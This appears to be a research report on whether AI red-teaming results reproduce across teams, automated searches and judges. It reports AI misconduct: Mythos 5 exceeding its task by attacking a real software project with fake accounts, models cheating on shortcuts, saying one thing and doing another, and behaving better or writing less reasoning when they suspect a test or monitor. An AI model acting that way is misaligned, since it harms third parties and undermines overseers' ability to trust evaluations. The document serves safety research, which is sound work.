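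He classified all five models correctly, which coin tosses would do about once in 32 attempts. Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had nearly always flagged the evidence about the other two in the transcripts, but that evidence was lost when the tool condensed thousands of conversations into a short report. Those two saboteurs' average scores did not stand out because the two harmless models also behaved badly fairly often. The human found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores.

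If one team had relied on the summaries and another had read the worst transcripts, they would have disagreed about two of the five models, even though they had tested the same things. The human also failed to discover during the game that one saboteur would reveal its plans when prompted to continue a sentence outside its usual role as an assistant.

An incident in July 2026 led two organisations to study the same transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created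 fake accounts to press for its approval.

A smaller test could easily have missed the problem. If nine in 43 is the true rate, a team that ran the test five times would have about a 31 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the worst behaviour occurs once in 43 runs, a team would need about 98 runs to have a 90 per cent chance of seeing it.

Both organisations then investigated why it had happened. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often realised they were being evaluated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) says that the two groups shared and discussed their findings throughout,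 so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be.

The UK AISI team also found that the result depended on whether they questioned the model or watched it work. They took the notes Mythos 5 had made on its progress just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack every time. Yet when the team asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Two teams using these different methods could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the model's judgement.

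Even the wording of the interview changed the findings. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked about harm, six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where the models had said that attacking would hurt real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed clear evidence of a gap between their words and actions. Two teams that each reported one of these counts would seem to disagree about three models, though neither count is wrong.

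### Companies and governments test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for behaviour such as flattery, help with misuse and attempts to avoid being shut down. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for invented facts, scheming, resistance to jailbreaks and how they handled conflicting instructions. Both companies also ran their tests on some of their own models for comparison, so several models went through both sets of tests.

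Anthropic and OpenAI did not set out to study reproducibility, and they did not match individual failures across their two reports. They also tested for different things. If Anthropic found that a model flattered people and OpenAI found that it resisted jailbreaks, the results would neither agree nor conflict.

Scoring also affected which company's models looked better. In OpenAI's tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and made more mistakes. On the same transcripts, the Claude models look better if the scorer counts false statements, but may look worse if the scorer counts refusals as failures to help.

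The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, kept the model and the task more nearly the same across teams. In its first joint exercise, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a single model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, faithfulness to a given text and multilingual ability. The exercise was partly a trial of whether institutes could run the same test in the same way, and small choices of method affected the scores. Red teaming involves much larger choices of method, which could affect its results too.

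The network's second exercise, which Singapore led, used translated prompts to test two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes also had people check the automated judge, because it did not always agree with human readers. Language affected which failures appeared, so an English-speaking team would have missed some of them. But each language had its own translators and human readers, so a gap between, say, French and Telugu may reflect the model, the translation or the people scoring the answers. Because the prompts were fixed in advance, the exercise could not show whether the institutes would have thought of the same attacks.

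None of this is surprising, because the field had agreed on little when these exercises began. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared earlier exercises and found that they differed in their purpose (which was often vague), what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened to the results. Feffer and Qian's later review of instructions shows that much of this variety has persisted.

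### What crowds find

Public events avoid the shortage of testers. At DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models in 50-minute sessions. It is hard to treat them as 2,200 separate red teams, because they chose different challenges from a set, sat next to each other, and competed for points, which gave them a reason to repeat whatever worked.

A few people often produce most of the attacks. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic hired 324 people, who produced nearly 39,000 attacks. About 50 of them, or 15 per cent, made roughly 80 per cent of the attacks. These figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded, but the group's findings must still depend heavily on who those 50 people were. A second group of the same size might produce quite a different set of attacks if its most active members had different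 interests.

Later competitions offered money and had far more entries. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which people made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3 per cent, made an agent break a rule, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. One person can repeat a successful attack with small changes, so the successes have to be grouped by mechanism before anyone can count the separate failure modes among them.

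Prize rules also tend to hide how often people find the same flaw. An organiser who wants new flaws has good reason to pay only the first person who reports each one, but people then stop reporting flaws they know no longer earn anything. The organiser may receive one report of a flaw that fifty people found. At the 2024 DEF CON event, hackers had little reason to write up single-prompt jailbreaks once the judges had stopped paying for them, so we can't tell from the reports how many participants found the same weakness. For a study of overlap, it would be better to pay for every independent report and remove duplicates afterwards.

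It is harder to say whether experts and lay people find different harms. The security engineer and the policy researcher at that event did, but they were only two people, and they had chosen different problems. The effect of nationality is hard to isolate for a similar reason. In late 2024, Singapore's media regulator brought together testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, in English and in regional languages. Testers from different countries asked about different stereotypes. The results can show that testers with local knowledge find failures that outsiders would miss, but measuring how much the testers themselves matter would require giving teams from several countries the same topics, languages and time.

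### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

Developers and regulators often care more about the overall judgement of risk than about a list of failures. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own judgement of risk several times in 2026.

The October review concerned Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour at odds with what their developers intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. Anthropic's case also relied on safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.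 Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised the result in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

Anthropic and METR reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the difference becomes important with the next model. A more capable model would remove METR's main reason for calling the risk low, while someone who trusted the safeguards might see little reason to change their mind. The two could therefore agree in October and disagree a few months later without either changing its view of the evidence.

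Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and did not search for failures in the models themselves, so their review is not a second red-teaming exercise. They describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers also started from the evidence Anthropic had selected for its report. The comparison would be more independent if METR wrote down its own verdict from the raw test results before reading Anthropic's.

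Agreement also varied between topics and over time. METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger of models automating research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR had much more access to private data for the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters even though the overall verdicts match, because a company may have to act once it accepts that a model has crossed a threshold.

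### Models that suspect a test

Two teams testing the same model, with the same tools and settings, may also see different behaviour because the model reacts differently to them. This can happen even when they try the same attack. A language model can often detect from the style of a request, or from an implausible detail, that it is probably being tested. If it then behaves better, a team with a realistic setup will report failures that a team with an artificial one does not see.

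The abstract of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which UK AISI published in December 2026, reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know that a monitoring program is watching. A team that relies on this text to spot bad intentions may therefore get less of it if the agent knows the team is watching.

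Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 per cent. It differs greatly from UK AISI's figure but probably doesn't contradict it, since the two used different tests and counted different things. UK AISI counted runs in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that inspect the model's internal activity and counted transcripts in which signs of suspicion were connected to a particular choice. By Anthropic's measure, the problem is growing, since the share was 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

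In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an extra line at the start said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

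Suppose two red teams each run this task ten times, and only the second includes the line. With Fable 5.2, the first team has a 98 per cent chance of seeing the model cheat at least once, and the second has about a 52 per cent chance. With Fable 5.1, both teams would almost certainly see it. Two teams that reliably reproduced each other's findings on the older model could therefore disagree about the newer one without changing their methods. These results are tentative. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one very obvious trap, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other tasks.

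Differences between testing tools can also unintentionally affect whether a model suspects a test. UK AISI extended Petri with a more realistic setup that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and found that models considered the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri alone. Two teams that both report using Petri might therefore give the model quite different reasons for suspicion.

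A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better or worse, depending on what it believes about the test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 often decided on poor evidence that its human targets were simulated and used this to justify attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues, however, found that models generally refrained from attacking when they thought someone was testing their alignment. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but a model may see no harm in attacking victims it thinks are fake, whereas it has a reason to hold back if it thinks examiners are watching for attacks. A second team's setup could therefore raise or lower the failure rate, depending on which belief it encourages.

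Some evaluators now decline to draw conclusions when a model's suspicion that it is being tested is too high. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the incident for this reason. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had the same problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no case of egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it had learned much about the model's alignment. If another team had also found nothing, the results would have matched, but neither team could have said whether the model was safe or had merely recognised the test.

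## Do automated red teams give the same results each time?

An automated red team can search an unchanged target hundreds of times, which no human team can do. When researchers repeat a search, the overall success rate often changes by only a few percentage points, but the specific failures found vary much more. Changing the team's instructions or its underlying model changes the results further. Agreement between automated teams can be misleading, because different AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

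### Attack, score, revise

Suppose the furniture shop tests its assistant with an automated team. One language model, the attacker, gets instructions to obtain a discount above 10 per cent and sends a message. The assistant refuses. A second model, the judge, reads the exchange and scores it 2 out of 10. The attacker receives the refusal and the score, writes a new message, and continues until the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out.

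A model usually draws each next word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random draws. People decide nearly everything apart from these draws, including the instructions, the attacker model, the judge's threshold and the number of attempts.

*Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers of an AI security scanner independently complained that repeat scans of unchanged code gave different numbers of findings. The numbers vary because each run involves many small random choices. If there are 200 of them and each has a 99 per cent chance of coming out the same way again, two runs will match completely only 13 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature makes each choice more predictable, but according to the paper, taking choices away from the model should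 help more. Two runs that make different choices can still produce the same report, because different attempts may expose the same flaw.

Results vary much less when a team replays old attacks. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), randomness in the models' answers to a stored set of attack prompts changed success rates by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. But stored attacks can become less effective over time. After the researchers released their prompts, one method's success rate on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5 per cent, probably because of safety patches.

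### The same search, run again

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) repeated six combinations of target and task three times each, with an AI attacker that tried to talk the target into unsafe actions. Only the attacker's side of the conversation varied. The standard deviation of the attacker's success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. For the model GLM-5 on one set of tasks, the mean success rate was 11 per cent and the standard deviation nearly 10 points, so a team that ran the test once might well have seen no failures.

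Two runs can also have similar totals but succeed on partly different cases. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an AI agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in the next, but only 45 in both. Since it reproduced 63 at least once, the any-two agreement is 71 per cent. *MobileCybench* (2026) has a similar result for agents attacking mobile apps. When agents had only the packaged app to work from, 25 combinations of agent, app and setting succeeded on both attempts and 11 on only one, an agreement of 69 per cent.

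Those agents worked on fixed lists of tasks. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured agreement between repeated runs of an open search, which is closer to red teaming. They had each of 24 AI configurations (a model combined with the software that runs it) scan the same open-source codebase twice for security flaws that were not publicly known, then matched the findings by root cause. Any-two agreement between a configuration's two runs ranged from 35 to 83 per cent, equivalent to a positive specific agreement of 52 to 91 per cent. At the low end, an average run found about two thirds of what the same configuration found across both runs.

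Some searches are far less stable. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, used an exploration algorithm to look for ways of hijacking an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. They ran two versions of the algorithm with five seeds each, and the number of findings ranged from 0 to 16. For one version, one seed produced 16 findings while the other four averaged fewer than 2. Most findings in the study were false alarms, so these counts reflect how often the alarm went off more than how many real attacks the search found.

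The lucky seed also affects Bhatt and colleagues' conclusion that giving the algorithm bonus points for promising behaviour cut its findings from 16 to 1. They tested this only with the seed that had produced the 16, and with most of the others there would have been few findings to lose. They advise against comparing methods on a single seed, and their own estimates stabilised after three or four seeds.

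An automated red team can get nearly the same results each time if the task is well defined and within the model's ability. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Claude and GPT-4.1 each got full marks in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o failed in different ways and places. The perfect scores are reassuring about the two better models, but they do not show how much those models' results would vary on a harder task.

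### Same outcome, different route

Two runs can also reach the same result by different means. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each attack a decoy server 100 times. The server ran three services, each with a deliberate weakness, and a run succeeded fully if the model exploited all three. Erdem also counted the distinct paths, or sequences of attack stages. The last column below is the share of all possible pairs of runs in which both succeeded fully or both fell short.

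| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Distinct paths in 100 runs | Pairs of runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 | 62% |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example of how little the route may matter. It got into the decoy's file server in 98 of its 100 runs, yet hardly any two runs followed the same path, and its 56 full successes took 56 different paths. Almost any run would have shown a developer that the file server was open, but training an alarm to recognise the attack would have taken many more runs.

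High agreement in the last column can come from repeated failure. Qwen succeeded less than half as often as GPT-4o-mini, but its runs agreed with each other more often because two of them usually both failed. It often declared the job finished after exploiting only one or two services.

Gemini was the most successful model but not the most thorough. It read the passwords left on the file server in 2 per cent of its runs, while Qwen did so in 60 per cent. Two teams using these models could both report an open file server and still disagree about how serious it was, since only the one using Qwen would usually have seen the passwords.

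Claude's results can't be compared with the other models' because Erdem mistakenly ran Claude at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.3, and an outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of Claude's runs. An early draft misclassified the outage errors as safety refusals. The models also attacked two different servers, although these had identical configurations. When a model got stuck, the control program moved it to the next stage, which will have affected some of the paths.

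### What the instructions change

Results vary partly because of randomness and partly because of what the attacker is told to look for. Feffer and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter in a controlled experiment. Building on their review of 228 earlier exercises and methods, they took five sets of instructions written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and UK AISI.

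A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest added instructions for making a particular poison. This gave 45 sets of instructions. The same attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each set, revised them in a loop like the furniture shop's, and used them against five target models. This made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 remained after failed responses were removed. An AI judge scored each from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

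| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / by subtype / by specific example | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with examples of attacks or harms | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

Examples made the largest difference. Before adjusting for other factors, they multiplied the odds of success by about 1.65, while definitions multiplied them by about 0.77. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger a refusal. The effect of detail depended on the harm. With more detail, success fell steadily for autonomy (from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent) and physical harm (from 14.6 to 12.5), but for psychological harm it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. After adjusting for the other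 factors, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of their order in the table.

The evidence is stronger for some properties than for others. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so those comparisons are experimental. They did not vary examples or definitions separately. Each of the five originals either had them or did not, so if the originals with examples were better in some other way, that could explain the apparent benefit of examples. The length comparison is also observational. The main patterns held when a stronger commercial model wrote the attacks and when it served as the target.

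The kind of harm a team looked for affected its success rate nearly as much as which model it tested. In the statistical analysis, a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied them by 1.24. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 21 and 20 per cent, respectively. All the factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, and most of the rest presumably depended on the individual attack.

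The study measured success rates, not which failures each set of instructions uncovered. Two sets might both succeed 17 per cent of the time with completely different failures, or one might reach 20 per cent by repeating a single trick. Feffer and colleagues argue that the range of harms an exercise finds is largely a design decision, since testers seldom find what nobody asked them to look for. That is plausible, but their experiment can't show how much two lists of distinct failures would overlap. They also refined the attacks with a single fixed seed, so it is hard to know whether another seed would have changed the rates by as much as some of the smaller effects.

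Galea Curmi and Wilde tested how prompts affect the number of distinct security flaws a model finds. With a minimal prompt, GLM-5.1 found an average of 30.5 per run. With a fuller prompt that listed categories of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms, it found 71.5. The stronger GPT-5.5 gained much less, rising from 80 to 86.5. They also found that giving the models a map of how the program's functions call each other changed the kinds of flaw they found, even where the total stayed flat. Instructions can therefore change both how many flaws a model finds and which kinds, at least in software security.

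### Auditors that miss the same flaw

When a flaw has been planted in a model, researchers can check whether repeated runs agree because they are right. Anthropic's auditing agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, and it solved the hidden-objective game in 13 per cent of single runs. At that rate, two independent runs would both solve the game less than 2 per cent of the time and both fail about 76 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the two failed reports might take them as confirmation that the model had no hidden objective.

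When Anthropic pooled many runs, the success rate was 42 per cent, about the chance that at least one of four independent runs would succeed. If more than four runs were pooled, either the process that combined the findings sometimes failed to select a correct answer that a run had found, or the runs tended to fail together. The figures may also overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic developed and tested them on the same game.

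Another of its agents held hundreds of conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

*AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, has an even clearer example of uninformative agreement. On a model that argued against AI regulation, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat, and in 15 of 16 when a helper model wrote varied openings for the target's replies and the target had to continue from them. At those rates, two runs of either setup would agree on whether they had found the behaviour 88 per cent of the time. Repeatability alone therefore cannot distinguish the chat-only runs, which usually agree because both miss the behaviour, from the runs with the helper, which usually agree because both find it.

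More runs do not help much when every run misreads the evidence in the same way. For example, one planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of earlier conversations directly described the growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery.

### Why agreement between models can be cheap

Hiring a second automated team that uses another company's model may not avoid this, because models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and also between more accurate models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time. On a question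 with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found that AI judges tend to make the same errors when choosing the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right about 92 per cent of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Together, the three provided as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent judges. A panel of ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, provided as much as about 3.5.

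Other tasks give similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their nine votes together were worth about two independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

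The cause is less clear. It could be shared training data or similar training methods, although Hossain and colleagues found that one such method, training a model on preferences between answers, did not increase the correlation. Models from rival companies can also share small habits. In the clinical security test, Claude and GPT-4.1 both usually chose 42 as their random seed, a long-standing favourite among programmers. This did no harm there, but two attackers that tend to start with the same move will explore less than two that start differently.

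These correlations all come from models answering questions, judging answers or making forecasts. None of these studies measured whether attacker models miss the same attacks. It seems likely that they do, especially since safety training may lead them to refuse the same assignments. Feffer and colleagues had to switch off their attacker model's step-by-step reasoning because the model refused to write attacks when reasoning was on.

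The best direct evidence on searching is more mixed. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the 24 configurations found 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive configuration found 160 (60 per cent) in its two runs, and the others added the remaining 105. But only 38 flaws (14 per cent) were found by just one model. The study confirmed 841 flaws in total, counting ordinary bugs with no security consequence, including 65 that none of the 48 main scans had found. Nobody knows how many more flaws the whole study missed.

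### What another run is worth

The case for automation is still strong, because most of these problems only show up in repeated runs. A developer can restart an agent from scratch as often as the budget allows, changing one tool or one line of the instructions to see what difference it makes.

Repeating a scan is also fairly cheap. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, a full scan cost about $108 with GPT-5.5 and $20 with Composer-2.5, which found slightly more flaws on average. Checking the findings adds to the cost, because between 5.5 and 34.5 per cent of the reported security flaws, depending on the configuration, were false or unconfirmed. Asking the model to check its own work helps, but it also discards real findings. Of 1,232 reports the models explicitly rejected, later review judged 680 to be correct, although many of these duplicated a finding the model had kept.

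A second run is often worthwhile. In *Patch-to-PoC*, it raised the number of reproduced flaws from 56 to 63 out of 100. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and further attempts added none, so the agent never reproduced the other 36. Bhatt and colleagues also saw gains level off when they combined many agents with different seeds. The first 20 or so agents found four types of attack, and increasing the number to 100 produced many more attacks but no new types.

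At that point it makes more sense to change the model than the seed, preferably to a very different model. Hossain and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six leading ones made it equivalent to about 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. The accuracy of the majority vote also rose slightly, from 90 to 91.5 per cent, although the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did better by themselves, at 93.3 per cent. While weaker judges can outvote better ones on a panel, a weak attacker in a search can add a failure to the list without removing anyone else's, provided that somebody checks it.

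## Do judges agree that an AI output is a failure?

Whoever checks a red team's findings has to decide which outputs count as failures. Researchers study this step separately from the search by giving several judges the same outputs and comparing their verdicts. People tend to agree well when they have detailed rules, and much less when they decide for themselves what counts as harmful or good. AI judges can disagree enough that the choice of judge changes which of two models looks safer.

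### People reading the same transcripts

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 of the conversations in which their hired attackers had tried to make a chatbot say something bad. Three reviewers rated each attack's success from 0 to 4, as the attacker had already done. Fleiss' kappa for the four ratings was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers grouped the ratings into two categories, 3 or 4 and anything lower, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Some of the first increase is to be expected, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 4. The researchers had also deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

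In later studies, agreement between judges ranges from near-perfect to almost none. In *JailMeter* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 responses to jailbreaks with a kappa of 0.86. In *Code Red!* (2025), three researchers agreed even more closely on answers to programming requests, after discussing the labels and choosing examples together. Clinicians rated chatbots' replies to simulated users with mental health problems in both *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026).

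| Study | Raters | Outputs | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 3 reviewers and the attacker | 1,000 conversations | 0 to 4 | Fleiss' kappa 0.32 |
| *Code Red!* | 3 researchers | 1,000 answers | 4 levels of harm | Krippendorff's alpha 0.95 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 90 conversations | 4 categories for each of 5 aspects | Krippendorff's alpha 0.77 |
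| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | 360 answers | 1 to 5 for each of 8 aspects | Krippendorff's alpha 0.15 |

The two clinical studies found very different levels of agreement, even though both used experienced professionals and trained them beforehand. One likely reason is the rating form. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had a 90-minute training session and written descriptions of each score, but they scored broad qualities such as empathy.

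### Mistakes and different standards

The psychiatrists disagreed most about how clearly a chatbot had stated its limits. Alpha was −0.20, worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague had given a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Each applied a consistent rule, so reading the answers more carefully would not have made them agree. Averaging their grades would give about 3, which neither thought most of these answers deserved.

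Bentley and colleagues' form gives a middle rating, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", to a chatbot that fails to remind users that it is an AI. Both psychiatrists could have agreed by following that rule, even if they had different views of what a good answer looks like. High agreement under a detailed form is therefore weak evidence that experts share a view of harm. Even with the form, the most common disagreement was between the best and worst ratings, which made up 27.5 per cent of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians.

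Jafari and colleagues also found larger disagreements about answers on suicide than about answers on ADHD, so the ratings were least consistent where a mistake could do the most harm. But with only three psychiatrists, it is hard to know how common each of these standards is in the profession.

Other disagreements arise because a judge is plainly wrong. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses from two older Meta models, and one researcher labelled the responses by hand. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 32 refusals by one of the models, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool looks only at the response and reacts to the mention of a bomb, so these flags would be wrong under almost any definition of harm. Reasonable people might disagree about another response, in which the same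 model was asked for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, while two others treated it as parody.

People make this kind of mistake when they lack the knowledge to check an answer. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

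### Who does the judging

Red-teaming researchers have no common standard for choosing human judges. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one researcher described hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, while others used students or colleagues.

The choice of raters can affect the verdicts. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated small panels judging prompt-image pairs, in which the images were AI-generated, by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 pairs as biased that the other panels marked safe. Dividing raters by age made no large difference for explicit and violent images. A team's choice of raters may therefore matter more for some harms than for others.

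Demographic labels only roughly predict what an individual will find harmful. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, after controlling for cultural values, most differences in harm ratings by ethnicity, age and gender were statistically indistinguishable from zero, while some of the cultural values had a measurable effect. But the estimates for several demographic groups were too imprecise to rule out large differences.

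Agreement also depends on which AI system produced the outputs. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), alpha for human ratings of harm was 0.82 for GPT-4o's outputs but only 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. A follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), again found more disagreement about outputs from Claude Sonnet models, and also about those from GPT-5. Those outputs may have been more ambiguous, or alpha may be low because nearly all of them got the same rating, which can also lower kappa.

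### Same transcripts, different lists

Two teams can report different failures even if they agree on how harmful each reply is. Suppose Teams A and B give identical scores, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), to the same ten replies from the furniture shop's assistant. Team A counts a score of 3 or more as a failure, and Team B counts only 4 or 5.

| Reply | Score from both teams | Team A's list | Team B's list |
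|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a 60 per cent discount code | 5 | Failure | Failure |
| Reveals next month's sale prices | 4 | Failure | Failure |
| Says a pine bench needs no winter cover | 3 | Failure | Not listed |
| Promises delivery by Friday without checking | 3 | Failure | Not listed |
| Issues a 12 per cent discount code | 3 | Failure | Not listed |
| Five other replies | 1 or 2 | Not listed | Not listed |

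Team A reports a success rate of 50 per cent and Team B 20 per cent. Any-two agreement between their lists is 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent, and kappa for their verdicts is 0.40, although the teams agreed perfectly on the scores. If the shop repairs the first two failures, Team B will report that the assistant passes every test, while Team A will still report three failures. If the teams published their scores, anyone could apply either cutoff and see that the teams do not disagree about any reply.

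In *Anecdoctoring* (2025), two people and an AI judge assessed attacks written for particular countries. Agreement (kappa) was 0.96 for the American sample but 0.65 for the Indian one, because one of the two people was much stricter. Lowering the cutoff from 4 to 3 raised kappa to 0.985.

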